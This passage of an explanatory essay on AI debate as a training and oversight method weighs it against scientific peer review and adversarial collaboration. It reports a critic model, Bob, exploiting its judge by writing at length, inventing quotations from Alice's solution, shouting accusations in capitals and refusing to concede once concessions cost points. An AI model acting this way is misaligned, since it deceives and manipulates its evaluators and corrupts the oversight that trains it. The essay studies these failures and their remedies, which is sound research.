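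In early runs, when the AI critic, Bob, had no word limit, it wrote at length, won almost every debate and ruined the training. The researchers restored the balance by holding its criticism to between 50 and 150 words, though a subtle error can take more than that to explain. They now think that a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and wrote his accusations in capital letters. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

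A further experiment helps explain why Bob turned to bluster. The researchers used the correct answers to train one version of Bob to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another version for bringing the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly, so convincing this judge of the truth was harder for Bob to learn than recognising it.

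It is still unclear how much training the critic helps. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the baseline. But the team also cites a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating several attempts and keeping the best. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising it added little.

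### The objection that science does not work by pleasing reviewers

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that training on a judge's opinion resembles how science makes progress. He lists several ways people arrive at new truths. They test ideas against outcomes, such as experiments and inventions that work or don't. They submit work to peer review. They work for years on problems they care about and share what they find, even when they fail. And they bet on their beliefs in markets.

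Hubinger groups debate with peer review because both reward whatever the evaluator approves of. He is sceptical of this approach because whole disciplines learned to satisfy reviewers by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. He thinks most good science comes from people who were not trying to produce impressive papers. As an AI counterpart to this, he favours letting a model work on a problem for a long time and then training it to reach the same result more directly.

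His other favourite is to train models to forecast and to reward ideas that would change the forecasts. The dispute over the software patch shows how outcomes could enter such a scheme. Suppose the forecast gives a 45 per cent chance that the speed-up will disappear with a cold cache, and B's argument raises this to 70 per cent. If the speed-up does disappear, B could earn

log₂(0.70 / 0.45) ≈ 0.64 bits.

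If it persists, B would lose log₂(0.55 / 0.30), or about 0.87 bits. B then gains by persuading the forecaster only when doing so brings the forecast closer to what happens.

Some scientists who replied to Hubinger were less confident that researchers act in good faith. One had watched colleagues become less honest over the years, leaving out inconvenient details and overselling their results without ever writing anything literally false. If pressure to publish erodes good faith in people, a developer can hardly count on it in a model under much stronger pressure to score well.

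The DeepMind team's case for debate, made in a blog post, addresses part of the objection. Many tasks, including open-ended research and judgements of quality, have no outcome that anyone can check in time. A single attempt by an AI agent can also run to millions of words or symbols, far too many for a person to evaluate. The team therefore expects developers to use AI judges whether or not they use debate. It suspects that an AI trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to find and exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the process prevents this. In debate, an opponent trained at the same time is meant to prevent it.

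This differs from peer review, in which a reviewer gains little by finding a flaw. The team compares Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. Bob may even lie, because developers discard his speeches after training and keep only Alice's ability to produce a first answer that can withstand his arguments.

But a debate with an opponent is still decided by a judge's opinion rather than by an outcome. Hubinger's objection applies fully to Bob's capital letters, which are a form of p-hacking, but it is weaker against a debate that includes a test. Another researcher who replied to Hubinger suggested that systems rewarded only for one another's approval could settle on a shared fiction, and that checking even a small share of their claims by experiment might prevent this, though he had not yet tested the idea. If it works, the joint experiment of an adversarial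 collaboration would have a second use, since a debater has less to gain from rhetoric when any of its claims might be checked with a cold-cache run.

### What AI disputants can do that scientists cannot

AI debaters can swap sides completely. When Arnesen and colleagues ranked their debaters, they ran every question twice, reversing the sides the second time, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Kahneman, by contrast, could not have spent a month sincerely defending Hertwig's theory. The closest human equivalent is probably the template by McQueen and Müller, in which a critic practises defending the other side's view.

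Swapping sides also separates a debater's strength from the strength of its position. Suppose a model wins 80 per cent of its debates when it defends A's explanation of the faster program, and 40 per cent when it defends B's against the same opponent. Its average is 60 per cent, 10 points above an even match. The position it defends moves its win rate 20 points above or below that average. A's explanation is therefore easier to defend before this judge, either because it is true or because the judge is biased towards it.

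Speaking order needs the same treatment. When Carro and colleagues let one debater see the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the researchers could show the judge the same speeches in both orders and average the verdicts.

Scientists can rarely repeat an adversarial collaboration. The Cogitate study took seven years, whereas an operator can run the same AI debate a hundred times overnight and see how much the verdict varies. If one debater wins 70 of the hundred, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Repetition averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time, such as treating 91 as prime.

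An operator can also restart an AI debate from the middle. During training, the DeepMind researchers held the earlier part of a debate fixed, generated several versions of one turn, and continued the debate from each version to the end. Any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from that turn. Nobody can rerun the 1996 argument between Kahneman and Gigerenzer to find out whether a particular reply made it worse. With AI debaters, the operator can measure whether a rebuttal ever changes a verdict and drop it if it doesn't.

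A new copy of a model can start with no memory of the dispute, which makes blind analysis and checks on earlier predictions easy. Telling a model to ignore something it has seen works much less well. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a finding that an earlier score biases a model's judgement towards that score even when the instructions say to ignore it, so they never show their auditor what a quotation was supposed to prove.

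Finally, a debater has no career to protect. It will not spend eight years resisting a result, as Kahneman and Treisman did, and admitting an error can hurt only its current score. In training, though, the score can have the same effect as wounded pride, and Bob stopped conceding once concessions lost him points. Without a reputation to lose, a debater also has less reason to be honest. A scientist who invented a quotation from an opponent's paper would risk lasting disgrace, while Bob risked one low score from a judge who seldom noticed. Software could catch every misquotation, because the solution Bob misquoted was in the same transcript.
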